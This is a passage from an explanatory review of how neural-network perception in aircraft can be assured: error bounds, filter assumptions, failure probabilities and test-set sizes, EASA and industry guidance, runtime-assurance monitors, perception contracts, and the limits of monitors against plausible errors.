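- **m** is a measure of how far the network's answer is from the right one, such as the squared distance in pixels. Lower is better.
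- **E[ … ]** is the average over all the images the system will meet, including those that nobody has collected.
- **E_D** is the average error that developers observed on their dataset D.
- **ε** is an allowance for the images outside D. It shrinks towards zero as D grows.

Suppose a network that marks runway corners has an average squared error of 4.0 on D, and the allowance is 0.5. The average in use should then be below 4.5. Such bounds hold with a stated high probability, not certainty, because the images the developers drew may be unrepresentative by chance.

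The bound also depends on how D was collected. Cima and colleagues require the development images and the images in operation to come independently from the same distribution. If D contains few hazy mornings and the aircraft flies mostly on hazy mornings, the bound does not apply to its actual operation. Cima and colleagues suggest comparing simple quantities, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast, between the dataset and the intended operation. A mismatch proves that the images come from the wrong distribution, but a match does not prove that they come from the right one, since two sets of images can agree in brightness and altitude and differ in what they show.

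### What filtering and fusion require

A raw sensor reading seldom goes straight to the controls. A filter combines it with a prediction from the previous moment, and fusion combines it with readings from other kinds of sensor. The best-known filter is the Kalman filter. For a single quantity, each step is

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If P is 1 and R is 4, K is 0.2, and the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the new measurement. An engineer who wrongly believes R is 1 will set K to 0.5, and bad measurements will move the estimate much too far.

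Cima and colleagues list what has to be true of a network's errors before these methods work as intended:

- The average error is zero.
- Engineers know the covariances, meaning how large the errors are and how errors in different outputs go together. The left and right corners of a runway may, for instance, tend to shift in the same direction.
- The errors at different times are uncorrelated.
- The errors are uncorrelated with the process noise, which is the random disturbance that makes the aircraft depart from its predicted path, and with the initial state. A gust that tilts the aircraft, and thereby tilts the image into a view the network handles badly, would break this condition.

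The Kalman filter is the best possible filter if the errors follow a bell curve. If they don't, it is still the best filter that uses only weighted sums.

The bound on average squared error doesn't show even that the errors average to zero. A network that places every corner two pixels too low has an average squared error of 4.0, and so does a network that is randomly two pixels too high half the time and two pixels too low the other half. A filter that averages 25 independent frames reduces the typical random error from 2 pixels to 0.4, but no amount of averaging reduces the constant offset.

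Correlation over time also makes averaging less effective. If the random errors in any two of those 25 frames have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 1.4 pixels, and adding more frames barely reduces it. Cima and colleagues expect such correlation when a network does badly on a group of similar images, because the next frame looks almost the same.

Proponents of the sensor view start with the same repairs that defenders of the design-error view recommend. Developers can then test statistically whether the remaining errors average zero. They should also compute the average for separate parts of the operating domain, because a good overall average can hide a region where the network performs poorly. The sensor view therefore still requires developers to search for systematic errors, and they can trust a filter only with the errors that remain after that search.

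Ordinary sensors break these conditions too. On the A330, the two angle-of-attack sensors on the right side could be wrong together when the aircraft slipped sideways. Engineers could explain that error by the sensors' position on the fuselage and work out when it would occur. Networks usually have no such geometry to reason from, so engineers have to find correlated errors by testing.

### Estimating uncertainty when repeated runs agree

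A sensor's data sheet gives its uncertainty, often as a 95 percent confidence interval. Over a long series of measurements, about 95 percent of these intervals contain the true value. The usual way to find the interval's width is to measure the same thing many times. Metrologists call this a type A method and every other way of estimating uncertainty type B.

A fixed network always gives the same answer for the same stored image, so a type A method would put its uncertainty at zero. Cima and colleagues suggest several other sources of variation. Engineers can treat successive video frames as repeated measurements, after correcting for the aircraft's movement between them. They can add artificial noise to the image and see how much the answer changes, or run several networks on the same image and compare the results. In a simulator, they can generate many small variations of a scene that don't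 change the right answer.

All of these methods measure how sensitive the answer is to some change, so they can reveal an isolated error that disappears when a few pixels differ. They are less effective at catching an error with a stable cause. Daedalean's network labelled a traffic cone a helicopter, and the cone would still be cone-shaped in the next frame and under a little added noise, so the answers might agree closely and still be wrong. Comparing several networks helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

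One type B method estimates uncertainty from the network's errors on a large set of test images. This involves repetition, but with different inputs, so the result describes the whole set and not the current image. Another option is to train the network to output its own uncertainty. Many networks already give each possible class a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. These scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 300 of 1,000 detections with a score of 0.7 should be wrong. Cima and colleagues warn that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Developers can rescale the scores after training with a simple formula fitted to separate images, but the correction is again right only on average over those images, and it assumes that the images in service are similar.

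### From systematic errors to a failure probability

If a network always gives the same answer to the same image, it may seem wrong to speak of its probability of failure at all. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, accepts that the network is deterministic and puts the chance somewhere else, in the arrival of the inputs. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the failure probability as

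P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · P(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input x. P(x) is how often x occurs in use, and 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. This is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, weighted by frequency as in Burton's criterion.

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The following invented figures are for one network and 100,000 encounters with such a sign at each of two airports. In a given situation, the network either always finds the sign or always misses it.

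| Situation | Network's result | Encounters at airport A | Encounters at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | Finds the sign | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Night, sign lit | Finds the sign | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Rain | Finds the sign | 4,985 | 9,900 |
| Low sun behind the sign | Misses the sign | 10 | 80 |
| Snow on part of the sign | Misses the sign | 5 | 20 |

The network misses 15 signs in 100,000 at airport A (a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴) and 100 in 100,000 at airport B (1 × 10⁻³). Its coefficients and its answer in every row are the same at both airports, but it fails nearly seven times as often at B because low sun and snow are more common there.

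Safety engineers can put such a number into a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to the failures that could cause it. When any one of several rare failures can cause the event, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If the display and the other hardware together fail in 3 of every 100,000 encounters, the total failure rate at airport A is about 18 in 100,000. The calculation is the same whether a failure comes from a broken wire or from low sun.

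Pai's target for the network is 2 × 10⁻⁴. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, then halved it on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. The invented network would meet the target at A and exceed it fivefold at B. A manufacturer that tested only with A's mix would not see this in the test score.

Hardware failure rates also depend on use, since probes ice up more often on some routes than on others, but a learned component's rate can depend more sharply on a few rare conditions. In this example, a pilot who approaches a sign with low sun behind it gets no warning, whatever the average failure rate. Pai acknowledges that the probability stays constant only while the input distribution does, and advises defining the period over which it is fair to assume that the distribution is constant.

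The definition would also apply to conventional software. The A330's angle-of-attack algorithm had a failure probability of this kind before its first flight, but its designers could not have calculated it, because they had not thought of the double spike and so had no frequency for it. Pai's formula has the same weakness, since it requires a frequency for every input that matters, including unusual ones. Pai wants developers to include abnormal inputs when they define the operating domain, and treats a network's fragility to them as a sign that the domain was inadequately defined. This is sound advice for heavy rain or a dirty lens, but developers cannot assign a frequency to an object they have not thought of.

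### Safety targets and test-set sizes

A quantitative safety objective is the maximum probability allowed for a failure. For a small aircraft, a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the pilots' workload, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this limit among the parts of the system, but so far they have given a share only to hardware, and the recommended practice leaves software errors out of fault trees. Pai adds the network's errors to the tree but still leaves out errors in the conventional software around the network.

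If the network is treated as an imperfect sensor, developers can compare it with a number from the safety assessment, so they know what it has to achieve. Under the design-error view, they can keep finding and correcting mistakes without learning whether they have done enough. Pai also proves that for a network with a yes-or-no output, the failure probability equals the generalisation error (the average error on new inputs) when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0. Machine-learning engineers already estimate the generalisation error from held-out images. The bound from Cima and colleagues also limits the failure probability if m is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

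The same mathematics yields a size for the test set. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an observed average can stray from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of independent test images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured error rate and the true one, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger than ε. Pai assumes that the system combines 12 images of each sign, and uses this to convert the safety target into a limit for single images. The network is allowed to miss the sign in at most 10 percent of test images, and a miss rate of 12.4 percent would only just meet the system's target. Pai sets ε to half the difference between these two rates, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives 26,393 images.

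That test is practical mainly because the limit for a single image is so loose. The number of images required is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples the number. To show a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, with a tolerance of half that, developers would need about 380 million images under the same formula. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution, and that other methods need fewer samples. For example, about 34,500 independent images without an error would support a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99.9 percent confidence. The same calculation requires about 6.9 billion images without an error to support a probability below one in a billion, the target for catastrophic failures.

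These images must also be independent. A minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500 frames, but it may show only one sign in one kind of light. Pai concedes that images in operation are correlated, so the independence assumption fails. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must then check the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences. Separating the two steps is reasonable, but it means that a measured miss rate below 10 percent doesn't by itself show that the system meets the safety target.

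Pai's example also keeps the problem manageable. The failure counts as minor because the pilots are still looking out for the signs. Pai assumes that the camera works and that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. The second assumption excludes the kind of error that Daedalean's network made with the traffic cone. Pai acknowledges that false alarms and misclassifications still have to be added to the analysis, and that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

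Even so, the approach lets engineers use methods they already have. A network with a measured error rate can go into a fault tree, and one with known error variances can go into a Kalman filter alongside radar. Cima and colleagues prefer this to relying on an outside monitor, which they argue may have to be as complex as the network.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

Regulators are moving towards a combination of this view and the design-error view. Pai expects them to require both a development assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for each learned component, so developers would have to show a disciplined process and meet a numerical target. The latest final version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 from March 2024, proposes linking safety objectives to performance metrics. According to Pai, it doesn't explain how to derive a metric from an objective or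 what values would be acceptable.

EASA (2026) released a draft successor to Issue 2, Proposed Issue 03, in June and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 2 covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The draft adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions.

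The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is drafting the regulatory requirements separately. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when Ryan (2026) reported on the process that September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A planned second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

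In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants should show that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, that the data represent that domain, and that the results connect to the aircraft's safety assessment. It adds that authorities should ask how the operator will detect drift in the data after the system enters service. An applicant whose network moved from airport A to airport B would have to answer that question. The paper doesn't set an error rate that a network has to meet.

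Industry is writing its own standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, through a joint committee of SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from that month gave June 2026 as the publication target. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its working group on AI, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

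In its scope statement, the working group attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. That description doesn't fit a network with fixed coefficients, whose outputs vary only because its inputs do. This affects what an applicant has to prove, since a failure probability for such a network means little without evidence about the mix of inputs. Parts of Pai's work have informed the committee, so the standard may contain a similar method for deriving an error rate from a safety objective. The committee's collection of worked use cases, which could show applicants how such a method is applied, is not due until the end of June 2027.

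## The view that perception can stay untrusted if its effects are bounded

Nobody can be sure of finding every error in a network, and an error rate holds only for the mix of inputs used to measure it. Some engineers therefore try to make the vehicle safe without having to find every error or know the error rate. They surround the network with a simpler system that they can verify by established methods, and rely on that system for safety. The network may then be wrong at an unknown rate, as long as the outer system intervenes before a wrong output does harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this as minimising the trust that developers place in learned parts.

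Some aircraft already have this kind of protection against pilot errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins by describing an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive. The engineers who built that system had to work out from the aircraft's position, motion and a terrain map when it was about to hit the ground, but they did not have to know how often pilots lose consciousness or why.

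### Monitor, switch and fallback

The usual name for this arrangement is runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft first published in 2017, divides it into four parts:

- a complex function that nobody can fully verify, such as a network that steers the aircraft
- a safety monitor that checks for dangerous conditions
- a switch that takes control away from the complex function
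- a recovery function, or fallback, that brings the vehicle to a safe state

A monitor can examine the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs. It can also ignore the network and check the vehicle itself, for example whether the vehicle is still on the runway.

The flight control computer treats a suspect angle-of-attack sensor in much the same way, but after it rejects one sensor, two others still measure the same angle and the flight continues normally. An aircraft seldom carries a conventional system that can do everything the network does, because it would then hardly need the network, so the fallback is usually more limited, such as stopping or climbing away. The computer can also reject a broken sensor for the rest of the flight, because the sensor will probably stay broken. A network that fails in low sun may work again after the next turn, so designers want a way to return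 to normal operation.

The network still needs some assurance of its own. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains what current practice would require if the whole function needs development assurance level A, the strictest. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet level A, and the network can drop to level C but no lower. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can meet the last requirement by keeping the two separate, but doubt that anyone can yet meet the others for a learned component.

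### Automated taxiing

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration that the avionics maker Collins Aerospace built for DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that would make an experimental Boeing taxiing system of this kind fail. In some of them, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining removed several of the failures.

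Collins added four monitors:

| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it | Trusted to keep the aircraft safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements to track the distance from the centreline | Whenever it is available and accurate enough | Yes |
| Classical vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns in the image | When GPS is missing or less accurate; it also resets the GPS position | Yes |
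| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good position | When GPS and classical vision are both unavailable | Yes |
| Input check | Judges whether the image resembles the training images | To allow a return to normal after an intervention | No |

A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then checks where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked now, and commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT.

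Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The GPS monitor places it 6 metres to the right, give or take 1 metre, and it is drifting outwards at 0.8 metres per second. Steady braking would take 5 seconds, during which it would drift another 0.8 × 5 / 2 = 2 metres. It would stop at most 9 metres out, so it can continue, but with only 1 metre of margin. At half the speed, the sideways speed and braking time would also halve, reducing the drift while stopping to 0.5 metres. This is why the system has a SLOW command. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and can spare the aircraft an unnecessary stop on the runway.

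The network's estimate does not appear in this calculation. If the network gets worse, the aircraft stops more often, but the 10-metre limit still holds as long as the monitors are right. The monitors can also be less precise than the network. An estimate that is off by 2 metres would be too imprecise for good steering, but it is good enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway.

Cofer trusts the three position monitors because they use conventional algorithms, which engineers can check against written requirements. Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code matches them. The proof covers the logic but not whether the positions are true, and a correctly written edge detector can still follow a seam in the concrete. The input check is untrusted because it is itself a neural network, trained to compress an image and rebuild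 it. If the rebuilt image is poor, the original was probably unlike the training images.

In Cima and colleagues' summary, the aircraft can also stop because the input check finds an unusual image or because classical vision disagrees strongly with the network, whereas in Cofer's slides the input check is used only in recovery. In either version, an error in the check should do limited harm. If it wrongly allows the aircraft to resume, the position monitors are still running and can stop it again.

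Collins deliberately tested the arrangement with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and ran at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These few runs show that the design can contain a network known to be bad, but they don't establish how often the monitors themselves fail.

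### Perception contracts

The taxiing monitors work because GPS and inertial sensors provide a position without the camera. If no other sensor measures what the network estimates, the controller has to act on the network's output, and engineers need to know how wrong that output can be before the vehicle is in danger. Nautilus, a science magazine, compares the problem to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit.

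Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. Let x be the true state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed, and let e be the conditions, such as light and fog. The network's output is h(x, e), the controller g turns an output into a command, and f gives the vehicle's next state. R is a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave. A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable outputs that satisfies two conditions:

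1. **Conformance:** h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every e in the chosen range of conditions.
2. **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Correctness means that any acceptable output leads to another state in R, so a vehicle that starts in R stays there as long as the network conforms. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the physics of the vehicle, without analysing the network, but they have to establish conformance by testing the network.

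For example, a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 metres to stop. The network estimates the distance ten times a second, so the vehicle covers 1 metre between estimates. As soon as an estimate is 30 metres or less, the controller brakes until the vehicle has stopped. The contract requires every estimate d̂ to be within 30 percent of the true distance d:

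0.7d ≤ d̂ ≤ 1.3d

The permitted error depends on the state. It is 30 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and 7.5 metres at a distance of 25. The proof considers the worst case:

1. The most dangerous estimates are always 30 percent too high. They reach 30 metres when the true distance is 30 / 1.3 = 23.1 metres.
2. The vehicle may pass that point just after an estimate, so braking may start up to 1 metre later, at 22.1 metres.
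3. The vehicle stops 20 metres further on, with 2.1 metres to spare.

If distance estimates could be 50 percent too high, braking might start only 19 metres from the obstacle, which is too late. Raising the controller's threshold to 35 metres would make the vehicle safe again. But if estimates could also be 50 percent too low, the vehicle might then start braking 70 metres away. A looser contract is easier for the network to meet but causes needless braking.

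The proof in this example requires only the errors' maximum size, so they can be biased and can repeat in every frame. A Kalman filter would require them to average zero and be uncorrelated over time. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the same principle to more complex systems, testing a controller against the worst possible sequence of perception errors combined with the worst disturbances. However, if the network misses an obstacle, it reports no distance at all, so the output violates any useful contract.

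*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find a contract for a simulated landing. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. A network locates points on the runway, and conventional code uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. The algorithm samples the network's outputs across many positions and lighting conditions, and fits a region around the typical output that contains a chosen share of those outputs. It then computes every path the aircraft could follow if the outputs stayed within that region. If any path leaves the safe approach corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some lighting conditions and tries again.

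After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a set of lighting conditions in which all the computed paths were safe. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 test flights under those conditions, but left it in eight of ten flights under the conditions the algorithm had removed. Some of the removed conditions would have been hard to guess. In nearly normal daylight with the sun at certain angles, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In dim daylight, the sun at those same angles helped.

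The weak point is conformance, because the proof holds only if every output satisfies the contract. Li and colleagues required only 90 percent of outputs to do so and achieved 92.4 percent on their samples. One of the 30 safe flights left the region that the aircraft was supposed to be unable to leave. The percentage is also an average over the sampled positions and conditions, and Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only if the distribution is the same in operation. So developers still need an error rate, but only for outputs outside the limits that the controller can tolerate.

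### Correcting the output in operation

A computer on board can't simply check whether each output satisfies the contract. To look up M(x), it would need the true state x, and if it had that, it wouldn't need the network. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. For an output y, they ask which true states could have produced it:

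M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

In the braking example, an estimate of 39 metres could come from any true distance between 39 / 1.3 = 30 metres and 39 / 0.7 = 56 metres. The corrected system passes the most dangerous of these, 30 metres, to the controller. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) also works back from outputs to a set of possible true values, but the set is learned from data and will sometimes not contain the true value.

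Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected vehicle stays in R. They assume that the network conforms to the contract, that the controller is safe when perception is perfect, and that there is a measure of risk for which any command that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. For example, braking soon enough for an obstacle 30 metres away is also soon enough for one 56 metres away.

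They tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. One network detected the vehicle ahead and another detected the lane markings. To build the reverse contract, they collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs in 20 weather settings. They then used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose coefficients are random within learned limits. Repeated runs on the same input therefore give different answers, and the spread of those answers serves as the set of possible true states.

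The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car finished every scenario safely. With the real networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe and caused no failures in the nine that were already safe. With the correction, the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception, so the added safety did not come from driving very slowly or stopping constantly.

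The car still failed in the other 12 scenarios. Miao and colleagues found that in each one the true state had fallen outside the predicted set at some point, which breaks the first assumption of the proof. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Some controllers evidently recover better than others when the contract doesn't hold. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method, while another method had no failures after correction in any weather.

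The improvement in difficult weather is large, but it comes from a learned component correcting two others. A Bayesian network is not conventional code that engineers can verify, as Cofer's position monitors are. An aircraft maker would still have to show how often, and under what conditions, the predicted set excludes the correct answer.

### Objections from EASA and Daedalean

Cima and colleagues accept that a monitor and a fallback can be a valid solution where possible, but deny that they can generally replace guarantees about the network itself. EASA does not recognise the 2017 ASTM standard as a means of compliance.

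Their most serious objection is that a monitor may need perception as good as the network's. If a system for detecting other aircraft misses one, a monitor can catch the failure only by finding that aircraft, which is the task the engineers could not trust the network to do. Cima and colleagues argue that if someone could build a monitor that good, it would probably be better to build the same capability into the main system. Fenn and colleagues add that many monitors for unusual inputs are themselves machine-learned, and that monitors for surprising inputs are hard to specify and build because nobody knew of those inputs beforehand.

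Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who take the other side of the debate, describe a similar difficulty in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. An autonomous vehicle acts on an internal model of its surroundings, so its safety depends on that model's accuracy. But learned perception builds the model, and nobody can assure that it is accurate. If the model omits a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same model will not brake for them.

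Supporters of runtime assurance reply that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals are consistent with one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this idea to flag outputs that don't fit the known geometry of the runway. The four corners of a runway have eight coordinates in the image, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no position and orientation will fit all four. Engineers use the same kind of residual check for ordinary sensors, and it requires no second perception system. It can't catch every error, since four corners marked perfectly on a parallel runway of the same size would pass.

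*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards, because developers need more confidence in the guards than in the learned sensor. This advice is sensible where conventional code can recognise the danger. But if the danger is an aircraft that broadcasts no position and appears only as a few pixels in a camera image, following it may leave the system with no guard.

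Cima and colleagues also object that stopping is not always safe. A taxiing aircraft that stops on an active runway is in the path of landing traffic, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The SLOW command makes unnecessary stops less frequent. Other phases of flight may have a different fallback. An aircraft that leaves the safe corridor on approach can abandon the landing, climb away and try again. This is a routine manoeuvre, but it takes time and fuel, so it helps less if the aircraft is already low on fuel.

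Switching to a fallback can also cause problems. Cima and colleagues warn that adding a monitor and a fallback may produce interactions that are harder to analyse than the original system. In conventional avionics, for example, the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm let a false value through when it returned from a protective hold. Formal proofs such as those for the taxiing system's selector answer this objection well, provided that the specification covers the transitions in both directions.

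The remaining objection is that even a perfect monitor only detects failures and doesn't make the network work. Cofer answers by separating performance from safety and relying on the network only for performance. If it is unreliable, the aircraft will stop too often and airlines won't buy it, but nobody will be hurt. This holds only if the fallback is nearly harmless. Suppose a fallback leads to an accident once in 100,000 uses. If the network triggers it on one flight in 1,000, there will be one accident in 100 million flights, but if the network triggers it on one flight in ten, there will be one in a million. In that case, the network's error rate affects safety, and someone has to measure it.

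Runtime assurance is most convincing for slow taxiing away from other traffic, because the centreline has a known position, GPS and inertial sensors can measure the aircraft's distance from it, and the aircraft can stop within seconds. Runtime assurance can also suit collision avoidance if the other aircraft broadcast their positions. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a second demonstration, in which a network uses positions reported by radio to plan the avoiding manoeuvre. Only the planning is learned, and the system can switch to a conventional planner if the network's plan is unsafe. Cofer also says in the talk that complex vision networks can't yet meet the objectives for the most critical functions.

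Landing supports both sides of the argument. In the Nautilus article, Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, divides landing into two main tasks, aligning the aircraft with the runway and checking that the runway is clear. For alignment, a monitor can use GPS and the runway's surveyed position, and the aircraft can usually climb away if something is wrong. But survey data won't include a deer or a stalled truck on the runway. If only the camera can detect the obstacle and the network misses it, Cima and colleagues are right that a monitor would have to find the obstacle itself.

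## Can a monitor recognise a wrong but plausible output?

A monitor can catch an error only if the error changes something the monitor measures. An ordinary sensor that sticks or spikes usually causes such a change, but a network's errors may change none of the usual measurements. Three invented cases from one landing approach illustrate this.

An aircraft flies towards a runway at 70 metres per second. One network marks the runway's four corners ten times a second, and conventional code turns them into a distance from the centreline. A second network lists obstacles on the runway. The errors are:

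- **Taxiway.** From the first frame, the network marks the corners of a parallel taxiway 200 metres to the right, which is as long and as wide as the runway. The aircraft is on the centreline, but the code places it 200 metres to the left.
- **Vehicle.** A maintenance truck is on the runway, and the obstacle network misses it in every frame.
- **Low sun.** As the aircraft turns towards a low sun, glare shifts all four corners. Over 20 seconds the calculated position moves 10 metres to the left of the true one, and it stays there.

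| Check | Taxiway | Vehicle | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: within 300 m of the centreline | Passes | No value to check | Passes |
| Rate: at most 5 m between outputs | Passes | No value to check | Passes, at 0.05 m per output |
| Freeze: corners must vary | Passes | Unusable | Passes |
| Residual against the runway's known shape | Passes | No value to check | Passes |
| Residual against GPS, threshold 15 m | **Alarm** | No value to check | Passes |

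Only one check fires, and only for one of the errors. The autopilot responds to the taxiway error by turning right, and the calculated distance from the centreline shrinks to zero, as it would in a normal correction. Without GPS, the data would appear to improve as the aircraft lined up with the taxiway.

If the network had switched from the runway to the taxiway halfway down the approach, the estimated position would have jumped 200 metres in a tenth of a second. The rate check would have fired, but for only one sample, because the later outputs would have followed smoothly from one another. A monitor that requires a disagreement to last a second would have discarded the alarm, unless it kept comparing new outputs with the last one before the jump.

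The checks cannot detect the missed truck from the output alone, because an empty list is also the correct output for a clear runway. A freeze test on that list would raise an alarm on every safe approach. A residual needs a prediction that the truck is there, which would have to come from another source, such as radar or a radio transmitter on the truck.

### Errors that fit the geometry

The runway's known shape doesn't expose the low-sun error, and a simpler case shows why. Suppose the code calculates the aircraft's sideways position once from the left edge of the runway and once from the right, then averages the results. The true position is 0. If glare shifts the left edge by 10 metres, the results are 10 and 0. The average is 5, so the error is 5 metres, and each result differs from the average by 5 metres, which is the residual. If glare shifts both edges by 10 metres in the same direction,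 both results are 10, so the error doubles to 10 metres while the residual falls to zero.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, give the general form, which they adapt from satellite navigation:

z = Hx + v + f

Here z contains the measured corner coordinates, x is the aircraft's position and orientation, H describes how the corners move in the image when x changes, v is ordinary noise and f is the fault. The equation holds for small changes in x. The code chooses the x that fits z best, and the residual is the part of z that this x does not explain. If a fault has the form f = Hd, it affects z in the same way as a change of d in x, so the code adds d to its answer and the residual does not change.

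The check works when the network misplaces one part of the runway but not the rest. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* gives an example in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When the researchers introduced the same shift across their validation images, the residuals were clearly separated from the normal ones. They also state that the check cannot detect errors that are perfectly correlated across all the corners.

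Extra points on the runway, such as threshold markings, would help against some faults. A monitor can expose k bad corners out of n only if the remaining corners are enough to determine the aircraft's position and orientation. Each corner gives two coordinates and there are six unknowns, so 2(n − k) must be at least 6. With four corners, k can be at most 1, or 2 if another instrument supplies the orientation and leaves only three unknowns. None of this helps against the low-sun error, because the shift it causes looks like a movement of the aircraft however many points the network marks.

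Bruvik and colleagues want to give the pilot or autopilot a protection level, a limit that the position error will exceed only with a very small probability, even if a fault has escaped the residual check. If the limit is too large for a safe landing, the aircraft must use other instruments. Bruvik and colleagues show that the protection level is infinite without some assumption about which faults can occur. Their calculation assumes that each corner fails independently with the same probability, which excludes glare that moves all four corners together. They also have no measured value for that probability. Networks that mark runways have no fault records comparable to the years of records for satellite navigation.

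An outside reference solves the problem only if it is precise enough and whatever caused the error doesn't also affect the reference. GPS doesn't depend on the light, but in the example its 15-metre threshold lets a 10-metre offset through. A more precise landing aid with a 5-metre threshold would catch it.

### Where the contrast is too sharp

Ordinary sensors can also produce wrong but plausible readings. The equation above comes from GPS receivers, which compare signals from more satellites than they need. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) notes that the older form of this check typically assumes at most one faulty satellite at a time. If several signals are wrong in a way that fits one false position, the receiver has difficulty detecting the error, as the landing code does. Similarly, a bent angle-of-attack probe that reads half a degree high will stay within a one-degree threshold, so the fault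 will go unnoticed until someone inspects the probe.

Learned perception errors and classical sensor faults usually differ in how large an error can go undetected. Voting can miss a bias in one probe only up to the threshold, whereas a network error that fits the geometry can be 200 metres and still go undetected.

Some network errors are easy to catch. The isolated errors that Cima and colleagues describe vanish when a pixel changes, so they should disappear in the next frame. Suppose a network misses a truck in one frame out of five, independently each time. The chance of missing it ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Software that tracks objects between frames would fill in the missed detections, but it would fail if glare hid the truck in all ten frames.

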